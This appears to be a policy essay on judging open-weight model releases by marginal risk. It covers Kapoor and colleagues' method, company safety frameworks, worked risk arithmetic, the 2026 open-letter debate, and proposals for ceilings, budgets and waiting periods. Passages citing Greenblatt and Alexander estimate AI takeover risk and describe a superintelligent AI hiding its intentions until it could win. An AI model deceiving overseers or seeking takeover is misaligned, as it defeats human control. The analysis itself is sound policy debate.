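The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds its method for assessing open weights around marginal risk. Earlier researchers had shown, for example, that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet.

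The method has six steps. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the current defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The studies could still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

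In their own assessments, they judged the marginal risk for finding software flaws to be low in 2024, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too, with better access to their own systems. They judged the risk for fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because Photoshop takes skill, whereas a novice can use an image model that somebody else has fine-tuned for the purpose. Many such models run on a phone or laptop. A general score built from coding and science tests would not have shown that these image models were risky.

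The cyber assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. Neither assumption is safe in 2026, so the assessment needs repeating. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their method is not a complete release rule, because it gives no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

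The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, brought the idea into government policy in July 2024. Its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor open models and gather evidence for possible action later. It suggested using the ability of the best closed models as one warning sign, because open models would probably match it within months or years.

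Companies then wrote comparisons with competitors into their safety frameworks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found such comparisons, stated or implied, at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could do this only if the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and it had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI used a similar comparison when it released gpt-oss.

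OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. But thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the third version of the policy also introduced regular reports that cover absolute risk, even where a model adds little to what rivals have made possible.

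### The same model in different years

In Tse and colleagues' framework, risk depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it, the setting in which they run it, and how much harm society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed the fourth. The same model can therefore be too dangerous to publish at one time and acceptable at another.

Made-up numbers show how far the risk can move. Suppose a model can turn a published security fix into a working attack. A thousand groups can afford to run it, 1% of them are criminal, and each criminal group attacks 100 organisations. If 40% of those organisations have not installed the fix, the result is

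1,000 × 0.01 × 100 × 0.4 = 400 break-ins

If organisations learn to install fixes faster, so that only 10% are exposed, the figure falls to 100. If running costs then drop and 10,000 groups can use the model, the figure rises to 1,000, though the model's score stays the same through both changes.

Suppose also that criminals already have another open-weight model that does this equally well. Most of the 1,000 break-ins would happen anyway, so publishing the new model would add few. A regulator has to decide whether the limit is meant to control the total harm, which is large here, or the marginal harm, which is small.

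Falling costs are a particular problem for open weights because a release can't be undone. A regulator who relied on the cost of running Kimi K3 to keep criminals from using it would be predicting that chips will stay too expensive for them for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

In biology, a model can help a non-expert write a protocol, but much of what limits the danger is outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But when 153 people tried multistage work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed it.

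Those other obstacles can weaken or strengthen while the model stays the same. One is order screening by companies that make DNA. The US government published a screening framework in 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Reliable screening would make every published model less dangerous, including those that nobody can withdraw.

### The case for openness

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against banning or restricting open weights. The letter had more than 70 signatories in July, including Google and NVIDIA, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. By August 2 it had 235, including OpenAI, which joined late, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

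The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They also make the usual arguments about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They add that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous, because a great deal depends on each one, intruders can breach them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

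Hugging Face's experience that same month is the best evidence for this. After commercial models refused to help, the company used an open-weight one to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. AI Frontiers argues more broadly that many of the best places to stop harm are outside the model. For example, cybersecurity companies fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. If so, defenders need good tools, and a limit on published models may deny them some.

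If the signatories are right about cybersecurity, a more capable model might lower the total risk once enough defenders were using it. Risk would then not always rise with the score, which is a deeper problem for premise 4 than a misplaced limit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He wanted rigorous tests before release to settle such questions.

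Each side may be right about its own example. A company can fix a flaw in its software within days, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast. So a level of ability that is acceptable in cybersecurity may not be acceptable in biology, even if one scale could measure both.

Tests before release can settle only part of the dispute, because they can show that a model finds flaws but not whether hospitals will install the fixes. Defenders don't necessarily need published weights, either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations without publishing it, which helps those organisations. The letter's argument is strongest for defenders who weren't selected, and for those whose legitimate work is flagged as an attack by a closed model's filters.

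### Whether to oppose a dangerous release

A release that will probably kill people could still be worth allowing if its benefits are large enough, a possibility the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes seriously in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked what would happen if somebody published the weights of a model that could give such help.

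Greenblatt estimates about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, compared with a world where only closed models with good safeguards have this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people by Greenblatt's figures. An extra 0.1% chance a year would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and Greenblatt puts the extra chance somewhat higher. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights, instead of offering the model as a service, are that large.

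But open weights could also reduce the risk that people lose control of much more powerful AI. They let safety researchers outside the big companies retrain the models and study their internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion of eight billion people. Reducing that danger by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, as many as would be lost from a year of publishing weights.

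With these numbers, the answer depends almost entirely on the larger danger. Somebody who thinks it is a hundred times smaller would need a reduction of one part in 160, which is much harder to believe. Open weights could also increase the larger danger. Greenblatt accepts that they help outsiders advance AI in general, which is probably harmful, and a tiny net increase would be enough to add another 100,000 expected deaths.

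Greenblatt concludes that the benefits probably exceed the harms but doesn't recommend campaigning for such releases, because the deaths are much more certain than the benefits. Greenblatt also thinks people worried mainly about a takeover shouldn't campaign against them, since that would use up political support opposing something that probably helps, but should still press companies to keep their safety promises. Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or can copy and sustain themselves without help. Models that greatly accelerate research into biological weapons would probably also be too dangerous, though Greenblatt is less sure of that.

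Several things besides the model's ability could change the answer. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and strict screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. If companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, there would be less to gain from publishing weights.

The blogger Scott Alexander is similarly neutral, but for a different reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he predicts that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run but sees no need to fight them now. Governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after small ones, so he would save political effort for dangers that give no warning. He argues that people have to prepare for an AI takeover in advance because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until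 it could win. He expects criminals with open-weight models, however, to do some billions of dollars of damage first, which would prompt the government to act. He also notes that Anthropic supports models without dangerous capabilities but leaves its position on others unclear, even though the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, where the median attack listed on Wikipedia killed nobody. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an attack that kills two people will be enough to cause a crackdown. He says the best counterargument is that attempts are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack before a large one.

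That counterargument seems serious on a rough calculation. If someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling attackers' effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of no attempt in those two years, and so no warning, is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent. At one a year, the chance of no warning falls to 14%, which is still high for a danger of this size.

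A government ban on further releases, imposed after the first attack, would also come too late for the weights already published. The attacker's model would remain available, along with any stronger models released before the ban.

### Five small steps

If people can already download a model, withholding an identical one prevents little harm and deprives honest users of a choice. But if a rule lets each release be slightly more capable than the models already available, the increases can add up over many releases, so comparison with existing models may not remove the need for a fixed limit.

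Suppose a rule lets a new open-weight model score up to 3 points above the best existing one for some dangerous capability, and the best now scores 160. Five developers could in turn publish models at 163, 166, 169, 172 and 175 without breaking the rule, raising the best score by 15 points. If a gain of 5 points doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete, as it roughly did on Epoch's general index, each model could complete tasks about 50% longer than the one before, and the last could complete tasks eight times as long as the original model could. A regulator could have refused the 175-point model at the start, but has no grounds under the rule to refuse it once a model at 172 is out.

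Keeping the marginal risk of each release small doesn't limit the total risk. The essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can make the marginal risk of any release as small as it likes by releasing more often. The total also rises faster with more developers. If ten companies each add 1% a month, together they add about 10% a month.

One company that ignores the rule can also lead the others to release more capable models. If it publishes a model at 172 straight away, the others may immediately publish models at 175. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. Both they and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compare the gradual version of this problem to a frog in slowly heating water. The report recommends checking marginal risk against an absolute level of tolerable risk.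 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* goes further and rejects any policy that judges a company's new open-weight release by comparison with its previous one. It calls this a slippery slope and warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the total risk from AI grow exponentially.

Counting only the marginal risk from each developer can also leave most of the total risk unassigned. A reader of *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and a 90% chance that whichever came first would be badly aligned and kill everyone. The total risk is 89.3%. Without one of the developers it would be 86.4%, so that developer adds 2.9 percentage points. The same is true of the other two, so the three contributions add up to less than 9 points, and more than 80 points are not assigned to any developer.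 The example is about building AI, but three companies that published equally dangerous models could all excuse themselves in the same way.

A new model may add risk even if an equally capable one is already available. According to Williams and colleagues, the second model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Harm from accidents usually grows with the number of users, so a second carelessly made product increases that harm regardless of what the first can do.

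Somebody also has to measure the best existing model. In August 2026, nine days after the White House told companies that its voluntary tests would exempt open-weight models, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful ones. If nobody tests the models that serve as the baseline, developers can overestimate their capability and allow themselves a margin of more than 3 points.

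### Ceilings, budgets and waiting periods

A regulator could keep the comparison and add a ceiling. With a ceiling of 170, the first three releases in the example go ahead and the other two don't. The ceiling is a fixed point, so it has the same weaknesses as premise 4, but it serves only as a backstop. The regulator can raise it when defences improve. Lowering it is less useful, because that doesn't affect copies people already have.

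Another remedy is to measure every release from the same starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. In the example, the fifth release is 3 points above the best existing model but 15 above the starting level. The paper's review of company policies found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use, though readers need to know it to interpret a phrase like "little added risk."

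A regulator could turn the cumulative figure into a budget, for example 9 points a year for all developers together. Three releases of 3 points would use it up, and the fourth developer would have to wait. That would encourage a race to publish first. The budget would also only slow the drift, which would still reach the 15 points in 20 months. It makes sense only if defences improve at least as fast as the budget lets models improve. *marginal risk is bs* mentions a limit on the rate of increase as a logical possibility but reports no known proposals for one.

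A waiting period makes more deliberate use of the time before release. Z.AI let security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and a longer delay could let software makers use the model to find and fix flaws in their products first. A fixed period is easy to enforce, but it helps only if defenders use the time. Release could instead depend on completing specific defensive work, such as getting updates to 95% of users or screening DNA orders reliably. Developers who wanted to publish would then have a reason to help pay for that work.

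Predictable release dates would also help. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal is mainly meant to help compete with China, but with a schedule, defenders would also know how long they have to prepare. Neither a schedule nor a waiting period binds developers in other countries, who may publish an equally capable model before defenders are ready.

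### Months behind the frontier

A rule that lets developers publish any model six months behind the best closed models is a waiting period of this kind. It still needs a capability scale, because someone has to match the open-weight model with an earlier closed one to tell how far behind it is. If they match the models by a general score, the rule sets a moving limit on a single scale. This partly accounts for changing conditions, but it still reduces the many dimensions of capability to one number.

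Suppose an open-weight model is six months behind on a general index, but ten months behind in programming and only two in biology. The rule allows its release. Anyone who expected six months to prepare for its biological abilities would have had only two months. Even within cyber, GLM-5.2 was further behind on a long attack than on short tasks. Alexander's argument that closed models would give the world about six months to prepare for a takeover also assumes that one figure describes the lag in all the abilities that matter.

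Companies and other organisations disagreed widely when NTIA asked them in 2024 how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI said six months to a year and expected longer lags in specialised fields. Meta thought a general estimate was impossible. Stability AI, which NTIA also quotes, said open models took about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only eight to rival GPT-3.5.

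A lag in months also does not reflect the size of the advance. The same six months may cover a gain of 5 points or 20, and defenders get no extra time to adapt to the larger gain. It is also unclear when the six months begin for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. If they begin only at general release, a company can hold back its open-weight competitors by keeping its own model private, but if they begin when the model first exists, outsiders may not know the date.

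A better version of the rule would measure the lag and set the wait separately for each danger area. Browser makers may need weeks to distribute a fix, while a vaccine programme needs years, so the same wait would not suit both. DeepSeek already compares models area by area, but its L1 and L2 levels have no fixed wait or ceiling, and its standard procedure allows more each time anyone releases a stronger open-weight model.
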